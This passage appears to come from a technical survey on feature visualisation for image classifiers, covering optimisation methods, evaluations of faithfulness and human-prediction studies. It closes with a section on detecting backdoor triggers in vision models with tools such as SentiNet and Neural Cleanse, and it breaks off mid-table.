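Another reason is that many layers in the network use a stride, moving the filter several pixels at a time. If a filter three pixels wide with weights (1, 1, 1) moves two pixels at a time along a row of seven, its windows overlap at the third and fifth pixels. The gradient of the summed output is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, so the optimisation brightens those two pixels more than their neighbours. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, show that strided layers produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient,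 though they say the noise is not fully understood.

### Penalties and random shifts

The squared-value penalty in the example prevents extreme pixel values but does little against noise. A smoothness penalty such as total variation reduces noise by penalising the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, so the picture for a unit that detects fine stripes may be misleadingly soft. A bilateral filter, which blurs an image but preserves its edges, reduces this problem.

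Randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image before each optimisation step removes patterns that activate the unit only in an exact position. For example, a unit with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) has an activation of 4 on a row of stripes with the same values. If the stripes move by one pixel, the activation becomes −4. The average over the two positions is 0, so drawing these stripes doesn't increase the average activation. Moving a larger shape by one pixel reduces the activation much less.

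### Changing the coordinates

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes. Olah and colleagues optimise the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels, and scale them so that fine stripes grow more slowly.

Two pixels are enough to show the effect. If the unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, a gradient step of size 1 in pixel coordinates changes a blank image to (2, −1), which is mostly contrast. We can also write x₁ = s + 0.1t and x₂ = s − 0.1t, where s is the average brightness and t controls the difference between the pixels. The gradient is then 1 for s and 0.3 for t, so a step of size 1 in these coordinates changes the blank image to (1.03, 0.97), which is almost uniform.

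With a penalty of 0.5·|x|², both versions eventually reach (2, −1), because the best image is the same in either set of coordinates. The path to it differs, though, and in a deep network with many local maxima, the path can determine which one the optimisation reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their version only reaches the same maximum faster or reaches a different one.

Their full recipe takes 2,560 steps. Each step shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again. Researchers still use variants of it. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) follows it to make eight pictures for each filter of a network that counts bacterial colonies.

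The recipe works less well on newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, applied it to a vision transformer and found far more fine detail in the pictures than in photographs, which did not happen with older networks such as VGG. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of each wave (how strong it is) at its average over a set of photographs and optimises only the phase (where its stripes fall). The optimisation can then change where edges and shapes go, but it can't add more fine detail overall than photographs contain. Six other classifiers recognised between 82 and 97 per cent of MACO's pictures for a ResNet, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the earlier recipe.

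### Borrowing realism from a generator

Penalties and Fourier coordinates make an image locally natural, but they do not stop it from showing six ostrich heads and no ostrich. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, therefore used a second network, a generator G, which turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. They search for the code y that gives the highest value of

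a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The weights of both networks stay fixed. The search can only return images the generator can produce, and these usually show coherent objects in natural colours.

It is then unclear how much of the picture comes from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training networks on altered photographs, some with their quarters rearranged, some with swapped colour channels and some blurred. The same generator produced rearranged, wrongly coloured or blurry pictures for the classes with altered photographs. This is good evidence that overall properties such as layout, colour and sharpness can come from the unit, but it does not show that every detail does, such as each feather in a picture of a bird.

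The pictures also got worse as the network under study differed more in design from the one used to train the generator. Nguyen and colleagues chose their settings by image quality, and found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the neuron. Choosing settings this way favours plausible pictures, whether or not they are faithful.

### Matching photographs and guiding diffusion models

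*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in selected layers have the same distribution as those of reference photographs, instead of maximising the activation. The references are either photographs from a class or the patches that most activate an inner unit. To compare two sets of activations, the method sorts both and matches them by rank. If a channel has the activations 5, 1 and 9 on the new image and 2, 4 and 3 on the references, the method pairs 1 with 2, 5 with 3 and 9 with 4. The mean squared difference is (1 + 4 + 25) / 3 = 10, mostly because of the 9. Repeated patterns and extreme activations therefore increase this difference unless the photographs have them too. For inner units, the method also weights activations by layer-wise relevance propagation, so that the picture of a beak detector doesn't include the grass behind a bird.

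ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 per cent of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4 per cent of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model, recognised 66.6 per cent of VITAL's pictures and 12.9 per cent of MACO's. VITAL's pictures of a class imitate photographs of that class, which makes the CLIP result less impressive. CLIP will classify an image that resembles photographs of candles as a candle even if the network under study relies on something else. Görgün and colleagues object that generators make it unclear what comes from the network, but VITAL's reference photographs create the same uncertainty.

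Diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, are a more powerful kind of generator. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for one of them, Stable Diffusion, until the resulting image activates the chosen neurons. The prompt limits what the method can find, since a unit may respond to a texture that no phrase describes. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the prompt and guide the diffusion model directly by the unit's activation s(x). They aim to draw images from the distribution

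q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images, and β controls how strongly the samples favour images that activate the unit. Suppose 90 per cent of natural images give an activation of 0, 9 per cent give 2 and 1 per cent give 4. The images with an activation of 4 make up 26 per cent of the samples when β = 1 and 84 per cent when β = 2. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images. But an image with p(x) = 0 never appears, however strongly it would activate the unit. In practice, p is the distribution that the diffusion model has learned.

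### What a stronger prior costs

A prior is anything that biases the search towards some images regardless of the unit, such as a penalty, a generator or a set of reference photographs. The linear unit shows the effect of strengthening the prior. Suppose the typical image is (10, 0) and the penalty is (λ/2)·|x − (10, 0)|². The best image is then (10, 0) + w/λ, where w is the vector of the unit's weights. The table gives this image for two units.

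| Strength of the prior, λ | Picture for weights (3, 4) | Its activation | Picture for weights (4, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (40, 40) | 280 | (50, −30) |
| 1 | (13, 4) | 55 | (14, −3) |
| 10 | (10.3, 0.4) | 32.5 | (10.4, −0.3) |

With a weak prior, the two units' pictures are very different and far from typical. Strengthening the prior makes both look natural but almost identical, so a reader would learn little about either unit.

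Real networks show the same trade-off. When Fel and colleagues made MACO's pictures without random crops or added noise, the class logit reached 11.7. Using both lowered it to about 5 but made the pictures closer to photographs of the class. MACO still beat the earlier Fourier recipe on both measures.

The right strength for the prior depends on the purpose. Fel and colleagues point out that a picture may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature. A backdoor trigger is an extreme case, since a strong prior for natural photographs may remove the odd patch that a defender hopes to find. For debugging, it makes sense to produce pictures with several priors of different strengths, because a detail that appears only with a generator probably comes from the generator.

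### Logit or probability

Maximising a class's logit shows what counts as evidence for that class, but other classes may share that evidence. A picture made by maximising the logit for hartebeest, an African antelope, may activate the impala output even more strongly. Maximising the hartebeest probability instead should favour features that distinguish the two.

Simonyan and colleagues got poor pictures from probabilities, and there are two explanations. One is that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the other logits. The other is that the optimisation is slow to start. If sᵢ is the probability of class i and aᵢ its logit, then

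∂sᵢ/∂x = sᵢ · (∂aᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ sⱼ · ∂aⱼ/∂x)

On a noise image, each of 1,000 classes may have a probability of about 0.001, and the gradient is multiplied by this probability, which makes it a thousand times smaller. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes this factor. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* recommends the logarithm for this reason, but Olah and colleagues found it no better than the plain probability. The logit is therefore a reasonable default. To see what separates two easily confused classes, one can directly maximise the difference between their logits.

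### Units that respond to several things

Many units respond to more than one kind of image. Suppose a unit's activation is the larger of 5c and 4k, where c measures from 0 to 1 how much the image looks like a cat's face and k how much it looks like a car. If both start at 0.1, the cat term is larger, so following the gradient increases only c and the picture shows a cat. If k starts at 0.2 instead, the picture shows a car. Neither picture shows that the unit also responds to the other object. If the unit adds the two terms, the picture will mix cat and car, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the unit needs both.

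Starting from different random images rarely solves this, because the results tend to look alike. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) instead build the starting images from training images. For a class, they take about 1,300 training images, group them into ten clusters by their activations in a late layer, and average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. Each average is the starting point for one picture. For "grocery store", the pictures included rows of fruit and the front of a shop seen from the car park. The network classified some of these pictures more confidently as a kind of fruit than as a grocery store. The method needs suitable images, and the user chooses the number of clusters.

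Olah and colleagues instead optimise several pictures at once and add a term that rewards differences between them. For one unit, a single picture showed eyes and curved edges, suggesting that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to the texture of fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur. For another unit, the varied pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. The extra term can add details unrelated to the unit, so each new variant needs checking on real images.

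Several pictures for the same unit may reflect one broad concept, such as different views of a shop, or unrelated concepts, such as cats and cars. Researchers call a unit that responds to unrelated concepts polysemantic. An engineer who sees only the cat picture might conclude that such a unit has no role in recognising cars.

### Directions instead of neurons

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which is a direction v in the space of activations a. Activation maximisation can visualise a direction as easily as a single neuron, by maximising the weighted sum v·a. Finding useful directions is harder. Olah and colleagues found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single neurons.

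The sparse autoencoder is now the usual tool for finding better directions. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of learned features, only a few of which can be active at once. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared these features with single neurons, using the real images that most activated each. People who did not know which was which rated the features as easier to interpret in every layer.

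Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, made a similar comparison with optimised pictures of units in a diffusion model. One ordinary channel gave a mixture of eyes, paws, feathers and fur, while autoencoder features gave recognisable roses, cables and human figures. They judged the pictures by eye. Every optimisation had to start from an image that the diffusion model had produced with the unit turned up, because without that start they got only noise.

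A clear picture can still come from an activation level that never occurs in normal use. In Szokalski and Modrzejewski's experiments, one autoencoder feature reached 10.6, although its maximum in normal use was 3 to 4. This matters because ordinary networks process such pictures largely along different paths from photographs, as Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't trust your eyes*.

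Some autoencoders switch features on and off with a hard gate, which complicates optimisation because its gradient is zero. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) replaces the gate with a steep but smooth function during optimisation, so the picture shows what a slightly altered feature responds to.

### The images that activate a unit most

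The simple alternative is to run the network on a large set of images, record the unit's activation for each and look at the images with the highest activations. Zeiler and Fergus did this in 2013, and showing the top nine became common practice. Because the images are real, they contain no optimisation artefacts and need no prior to make them look natural.

Choosing only the top images can hide a second meaning, just as a single optimised picture can. If a unit's activation is between 9 and 10 on cats and between 6 and 7 on cars, the top nine images will all be cats. It helps to look at random images from several ranges of activation, and to mark where in each image the unit responds. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes a unit that detects L-shaped corners only when the corner lies neatly within the grid of patches, which would be hard to notice from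 whole photographs.

Photographs also contain things that merely occur together. If a unit responds to lawn mowers on grass, the photographs do not show whether it needs the mower, the grass or both. An optimised picture sometimes does. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* describes a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting pictures contained branches but no birds. The researchers then removed the bird from a real photograph, and the network still mentioned a bird. In a subtler case, the top images for Szokalski and Modrzejewski's feature with the activation of 10.6 had no object in common, but the optimised pictures consisted of diagonal strokes, and the images turned out to share a diagonal composition.

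The method's most serious limit is that it can show only what the dataset contains. If none of the photographs show snow, a unit that responds to snow will seem to detect something else, perhaps white walls. Similarly, a unit's top images cannot show that it responds to a backdoor trigger if the dataset does not contain the trigger.

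## Checking whether the picture describes the unit

A picture of a unit is useful only if it helps people predict how the unit responds to other images. Researchers test this by comparing a network's internal activity on the picture with its activity on photographs, and by asking people to make these predictions.

### Feeding the picture back through the network

Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who can alter a network can falsify its feature visualisations, and then asked whether ordinary networks have a similar problem. Their check uses the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit stands for one class, so nobody has to guess what the unit is for. It has four steps:

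1. Make pictures for a class, such as "cat", with Olah and colleagues' recipe.
2. Run the network on these pictures, on photographs of the same class and on photographs of other classes, and record the activations in every layer.
3. In each layer, calculate the rank correlation r between the activations for pairs of images.
4. Rescale the result so that 1 is the average for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average for photographs of different classes.

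The last step uses the formula

similarity = (r_picture − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Suppose that in some layer the activations for two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.5, those for a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph 0.2, and those for a picture of the cat unit and a cat photograph 0.26. The similarity is then (0.26 − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.2. The check assumes that cat photographs activate some of the same units before the output because they share features such as paws, and that a good picture of the cat unit should activate those units too.

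Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on ten random classes, with ten pictures of each. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity stayed near 0, meaning that the activations for cat photographs were no closer to those for cat pictures than to those for photographs of pizza. It rose only in the last third. Two other measures of correlation gave the same result. The difference extended well into the middle of the network. A difference in only the earliest layers would be harmless, since a picture can have odd colours and still show the right object.

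One possible explanation is that the pictures look unlike the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with NINCO, a collection of photographs that contains none of the classes the network was trained on. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object still produced much more similar activations than a picture and a photograph for the same class did. Unfamiliar subject matter alone therefore does not explain the result, though the pictures may be further from the training data than NINCO is.

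A very high activation doesn't show that the picture describes the unit. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) studied a network that predicts brain activity, including activity in an area that responds to faces. An optimised image raised the area's predicted response about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the network treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

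### What a failure or a pass shows

If a picture fails the check, we shouldn't use it in place of photographs to trace how the network recognises a class. A middle-layer unit that is active on the cat picture may have no role in recognising real cats.

Geirhos and colleagues go further and conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images, but their evidence covers only one recipe and the last layer of one network. The correlation also includes every activation in a layer, whether or not it affects the class's logit. A picture that shows cats' faces and no background won't produce the activity that sofas and lawns do, even if the faces are exactly what activates the unit. The scale partly allows for this, because the backgrounds in photographs of cats also differ.

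Passing the check is necessary but does not prove that the picture describes the unit. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to the grass but its picture shows a realistic cow in a field, the picture will pass, and a reader will wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Photographs that strongly activate the unit would pass automatically and leave the same doubt about what it detects.

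A pass means even less for VITAL, because VITAL is designed to match the activations of photographs. In Görgün and colleagues' experiments, VITAL's pictures of five dog breeds fell in the middle of the clusters that photographs of those breeds form in the next-to-last layer. Pictures from the older Fourier recipe all fell on one point, far from any photograph. This result mainly shows that VITAL's optimisation worked.

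### What a maximum leaves open

Even a perfect search would also have a limit, because knowing where a function peaks doesn't determine its values elsewhere. Suppose two units each take a single input x between 0 and 1. The first unit's activation equals x, while the second's stays at 0 until x = 0.9 and then rises linearly to 1. A search for the maximum and minimum can return x = 1 and x = 0 for both units, with activations of 1 and 0. But at x = 0.8, the first unit gives 0.8 and the second gives 0.

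Geirhos and colleagues proved general results of this kind. They assume that the user knows the inputs at which a unit f reaches its maximum and minimum, and its activations there, f_max and f_min. The user may apply any rule to this information to predict f(x) for a new input. Always guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee anything better, because for any unit and any rule there is a unit with the same maximum and minimum for which the rule's largest error is at least

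(f_max − f_min) / 2

The proof uses a pair of units like the two above. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1, while the other reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 their activations are 0 and 1, so any single prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of them.

Geirhos and colleagues also considered the easier task of predicting only whether a new activation will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum. The table shows when knowing the two extremes guarantees a correct answer.

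| What the user knows about the unit | Is a correct answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No |
| It is part of a neural network, even one that fits its training data as well as possible | No |
| It is monotonic (it only rises or only falls) | No |
| It is convex (its graph never bends downwards) | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No |
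| It is linear, with one input | Yes, and the exact value too |
| It is constant | Yes, and the exact value too |

For convex units, the theorem guarantees an error of at least a quarter of the range, but the true figure is higher. The first two units in this section are both convex and give 0.9 and 0 at x = 0.9, so any single prediction for both is wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them.

A search can return the same maximum and minimum for two different linear units. If the units are x₁ and 1 − x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the search can return (1, 0) as the maximum and (0, 1) as the minimum for both. But at (1, 1) the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a penalty on the image could help here. In the previous section, the penalised picture of a linear unit showed the ratio of its weights.

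The result in the row for trained networks is weaker than it looks, because the proof uses invented training data for which the misleading unit is the best possible fit. It does not show that training on photographs produces such units.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested real units from Inception-V1. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. The references were either photographs or feature visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and chose the one they thought activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50 per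 cent of the time.

The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with feature visualisations and in 92 per cent with photographs. Without references, they were close to chance. Their correct answers were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Results were also similar for randomly chosen channels and for channels picked because their visualisations looked easy to interpret, so selective publication of attractive pictures does not explain much.

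Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. That reply is fair for ordinary debugging, but not for finding a backdoor trigger, which ordinary photographs may not contain.

Olah and colleagues had claimed a different advantage for feature visualisation, that it separates what causes a unit's response from what only occurs alongside the cause. If so, it should help people predict what happens when part of an image is hidden. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with photographs that strongly activated a channel. They made two copies of each photograph and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in both, placing it where it reduced the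 activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. The researchers recruited 50 participants online for each type of reference image.

| Task | With feature visualisations | With photographs | Without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Near 50% |
| Two photographs, second experiment | 72% | 91% | – |
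| Two photographs, only one reference image | 65% | 73% | – |
| Two covered copies of one photograph | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

In the covering task, feature visualisations raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points, and photographs helped just as much. Simple rules that use no references came close. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was still visible gave 63 per cent, as did always choosing the copy in which the square hid the less varied area. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better. The task is limited because a fixed square can't neatly cover an ear or a stripe, but the experiment still provides no evidence that feature visualisations reveal causes better than photographs do.

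More recognisable pictures might describe units better. Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well pictures matched a class name or a set of photographs, and to describe pictures in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. But the participants were never asked to predict a unit's activation, so the study measured how plausible the pictures are and did not test whether they are faithful to the unit.

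### Images that activate the unit less strongly

These experiments with two photographs used images from the extremes of each unit's range, which makes the task as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the task to 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time. Photographs helped more than feature visualisations in every network tested with both. Larger and more accurate networks were no easier to understand than Inception-V1, a network from 2014.

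The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by taking the test images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, with a matching change at the bottom. They kept the same references. Accuracy with feature visualisations fell almost to chance. Accuracy with photographs also fell sharply, and kept falling as the test images became less extreme. The units' activations formed a single smooth distribution, with no sign that the harder images were a separate group that activated the unit for a different reason.

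We would expect this from the theorems. A picture of the maximum can help people recognise other images near the maximum, but it gives little information about the rest of the range, where most images lie. An engineer needs to understand that range to know how a unit contributes to everyday predictions.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Human experiments are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of Inception-V1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about 25,000 dollars. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) introduced an early substitute that performs the same task using a measure of image similarity. Its results agreed with people's on the early layers of ResNet-50.

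Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a more accurate version called the Machine Interpretability Score. It uses DreamSim, a network trained to judge image similarity as people do. For each test image, the program takes the image's average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If one test image averages 0.7 for the strongly activating references and 0.4 for the weakly activating ones, its result is 0.3. If the other averages 0.3 and 0.5, its result is −0.2. The first image's result is higher by 0.5, and the program converts this margin into a probability. The unit's score is the average probability of the correct choice over 20 such tasks.

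The score correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. The researchers estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82, because the human accuracy for each unit was an uncertain average over about 30 people. They also used the score to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks, then tested those units on 236 new people. The people found the units easy or hard as the score had predicted, which is better evidence than a correlation with existing data.

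The program let the researchers score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores. In one network they followed through training, the average score rose steeply during the first pass through the data and then declined. They suggest that units first learn simple features, such as colours, and later replace them with features that people find harder to recognise. In a first test, sparse autoencoders showed no systematic improvement over the original units, although people in the study described in the previous section had rated autoencoder features easier to interpret.

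The main results use photographs as references, so they provide little evidence about feature visualisations. A high score also shows only that the images at the top of a unit's range look alike and differ from those at the bottom. Even an untrained network scored above chance, because many of its units responded to colour. The score can help researchers decide which units to study, but it can't show that a particular description of a unit is correct.

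### Exploring and confirming

Supporters of feature visualisation have good replies to these criticisms. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and they advised combining it with other tools, including dataset examples. The theorems also describe worst cases. People do better than chance on real units, so the pictures must carry some information about them. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and see no contradiction, since a reader's interpretation may be right for one unit and wrong for another with the same picture, and the reader can't tell from the picture which is the case.

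Geirhos and colleagues tried to identify which units are safer to interpret. If simple functions are easier to predict from their maximum, then units whose optimisation follows a straighter path should be easier for people to predict. Across 84 units, human accuracy tended to be lower when the path turned more sharply in the first few steps (rank correlation −0.36), but it had almost no relationship with the straightness of the whole path. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

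Combining feature visualisations with photographs is sensible, but it has not yet shown a measurable benefit. In the covering task, people who saw five photographs and four visualisations did no better than people who saw only photographs or only visualisations. Photographs also have weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues point out that many of the images that activate a unit above some threshold will be only just above it, so a small change in the threshold can change much of the collection. The theorems also extend to dataset examples, because two simple functions can have the same top five images and still give different outputs for inputs close to those images.

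Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend feature visualisation for exploratory use, where a researcher looks at a picture to get ideas about what a unit responds to. They advise against confirmatory use, where the researcher treats the picture as evidence that one of those ideas is true. A misleading picture wastes some time during exploration but leads to a false conclusion when it is used as evidence.

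If a picture shows striped fur, the unit might respond to stripes, to fur or only to the two together. A researcher can write down what each possibility predicts, then measure the unit's activation on new photographs of striped shirts, brown bears and tigers. If the average activation is 8 on the shirts and the tigers but 1 on the bears, the unit responds to stripes and doesn't need fur. Some of the photographs should have faint or partly hidden stripes, because the experiments with people show that conclusions about the strongest responses carry over poorly to weaker ones. For the unit that might detect cows or grass, the researcher can use photographs of cows on sand and of grassy fields without cows.

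Researchers can automate much of this work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, describes programs that propose an explanation of a unit in words and then verify it in a separate step. A separate check matters for pictures too, because an idea formed from a unit's top images will almost certainly seem right if the researcher checks it on the same images.

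## Searching a model for a backdoor

If someone searching for a backdoor already has a suspicious input, such as a photograph of a road sign with an odd sticker on it, a saliency map can suggest where the trigger is. If they have only the model, they have to construct a trigger by optimisation, much as feature visualisation constructs a picture. Both methods produce a guess that needs testing on other images.

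### With a suspicious input at hand

A trigger that works on almost any image should still work when someone cuts it out and pastes it onto another image. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, turned this into a test with five steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and keep the region that scores above 15 per cent of the maximum.
2. Find other classes that the image may contain, compute their Grad-CAM maps, and subtract those regions. In a face recognition network, this can remove the face and leave the trigger.
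3. Paste what remains onto a set of clean images and count how many the network now assigns to the suspicious class.
4. Fill the same region with random noise, paste it onto the clean images again, and record the network's average confidence.
5. Compare the two numbers with those for clean inputs, and flag the input if it is an outlier.

Step 4 is needed because pasting a large piece of any photograph onto an image can change the prediction just by covering the object. Suppose the pasted region changes the prediction for 90 of 100 images. If the network's confidence stays high when the region contains only noise, the region's content must have caused the change. If the noise also lowers the confidence, the region may have hidden too much of the object.

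SentiNet detected 96.22 per cent of attacks on average and correctly passed 95.36 per cent of clean inputs. At those rates, most alarms would be false where attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 images contain a trigger, the test will catch about 96 of them and also flag about 4,600 clean images. Even a correct alarm doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor, because the attacks tested included adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to fool a network that nobody has tampered with.

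A self-driving car can't discard a suspicious picture of a road sign, because it still has to decide whether to stop. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore cleans every image before the network classifies it. It removes the region that Grad-CAM marks most strongly, and a second network, a generator, fills the hole. The user sets how much to remove. The generator is trained on unlabelled clean images with holes of many shapes, so it doesn't learn to redraw the trigger.

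The filling step matters because the program also removes important regions from clean images. Removing them without filling the gaps lowered the network's performance by as much as 10 per cent.

Doan and colleagues tested the method on ten backdoored networks across four datasets, and it cut attack success from 100 per cent to almost 0. It worked on triggers that covered up to a quarter of the image. These results are much better than Grad-CAM's average recovery rates in Lin, Lee and Celik's experiments with planted triggers. However, the two studies used different networks, triggers and ways of choosing the region, so the near-perfect figure may not carry over to other models.

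### With only the model at hand

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed searching for a class that images can be moved into with only a small change. Making a model label every photograph of a face "person A" normally requires changing a large part of each image. If the model has a backdoor for person A, a change no larger than the trigger is enough. The method therefore looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign all images to a given class, repeats this for every class, and checks whether one of the changes is unusually small.

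A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which determines how strongly the pattern replaces the original image:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

If a pixel has the value 0.2, the pattern has the value 1 and the mask is 0.5, the new value is 0.6. A mask of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a mask of 1 replaces it completely. For each class t, the program adjusts m and Δ to minimise

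ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images x. The first term, ℓ, is large when the network does not assign the altered image to class t. The second is the size of the mask, which is the sum of its values. The program adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99 per cent of the images.

Trigger reconstruction closely resembles activation maximisation. Both methods follow gradients to change an input until a class output is high, and both use a penalty to select one of many possible solutions. But activation maximisation produces a single image, while trigger reconstruction looks for one change that works on many images. The penalties also differ. Neural Cleanse penalises only the size of the mask, so a small patch can contain any pattern, however strange.

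### The outlier test

Suppose the masks for five classes have sizes 90, 95, 100, 105 and 20. The median is 95, and the distances from it are 5, 0, 5, 10 and 75. The median of these distances is 5. Multiplying it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed, gives 7.4. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this number. The last class has an index of 75 / 7.4, or about 10, far above the threshold of 2. The class with a mask of 105 has an index of 1.35. The test would not flag this class even if its index were higher, because only unusually small masks are suspicious.

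*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) wrongly describes any model with an index above 2 as more than 95 per cent likely to have a backdoor. The 95 per cent comes from the normal distribution and applies to one class at a time. In a model with 1,283 classes and normally distributed mask sizes, about 29 classes would have suspiciously small masks by chance. The probability of a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

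Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, and the clean versions were all below 2. But in the backdoored model that recognised 1,283 faces, the test flagged 23 classes the backdoor didn't target, along with the one it did. It flagged none in the clean version of that model. Because of the wrongly flagged classes, the threshold is best treated as a rule of thumb.

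Running the search for every class of that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping the searches early, then completing them only for the most suspicious classes and a random sample for comparison, reduced the time to 1.3 hours. For the largest models, a full search could take up to 17 days.

### Does the reconstructed trigger look like the real one?

The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5 per cent of images, but they were not always good pictures of the original triggers.

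| Backdoored model | Size of the original trigger | Size of the reconstructed mask |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 15 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 23 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574 |

In the first four models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly similar, but in the last two it differed in both position and appearance. It still strongly activated the same neurons as the original, so it was another way to set off the same backdoor, but it would have misled anyone who used it to look for stickers in old photographs.

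Two other methods search in related ways. TABOR, by Guo and colleagues, adds further penalties on the reconstructed trigger. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that TABOR recovered triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger and more complex ones. Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) raises the activation of one neuron at a time and looks for neurons that push the output towards the same class whatever the input is. It then tries to reconstruct a trigger that activates them.

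ABS depends on the backdoor using only a few neurons. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was not true of the models in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. The assumption behind Neural Cleanse, that one class has a much smaller mask than the others, also did not hold for those models.

### Twelve known backdoors

A numerical test can flag a possible backdoor without showing what the trigger is. Casper and colleagues tested whether explanation tools help people identify the trigger. They put 12 backdoors into a ResNet-50 that classified photographs into 1,000 classes. The triggers were of three types, all easy for a person to recognise.

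| Type of trigger | The four triggers | How often they worked |
|---|---|---|
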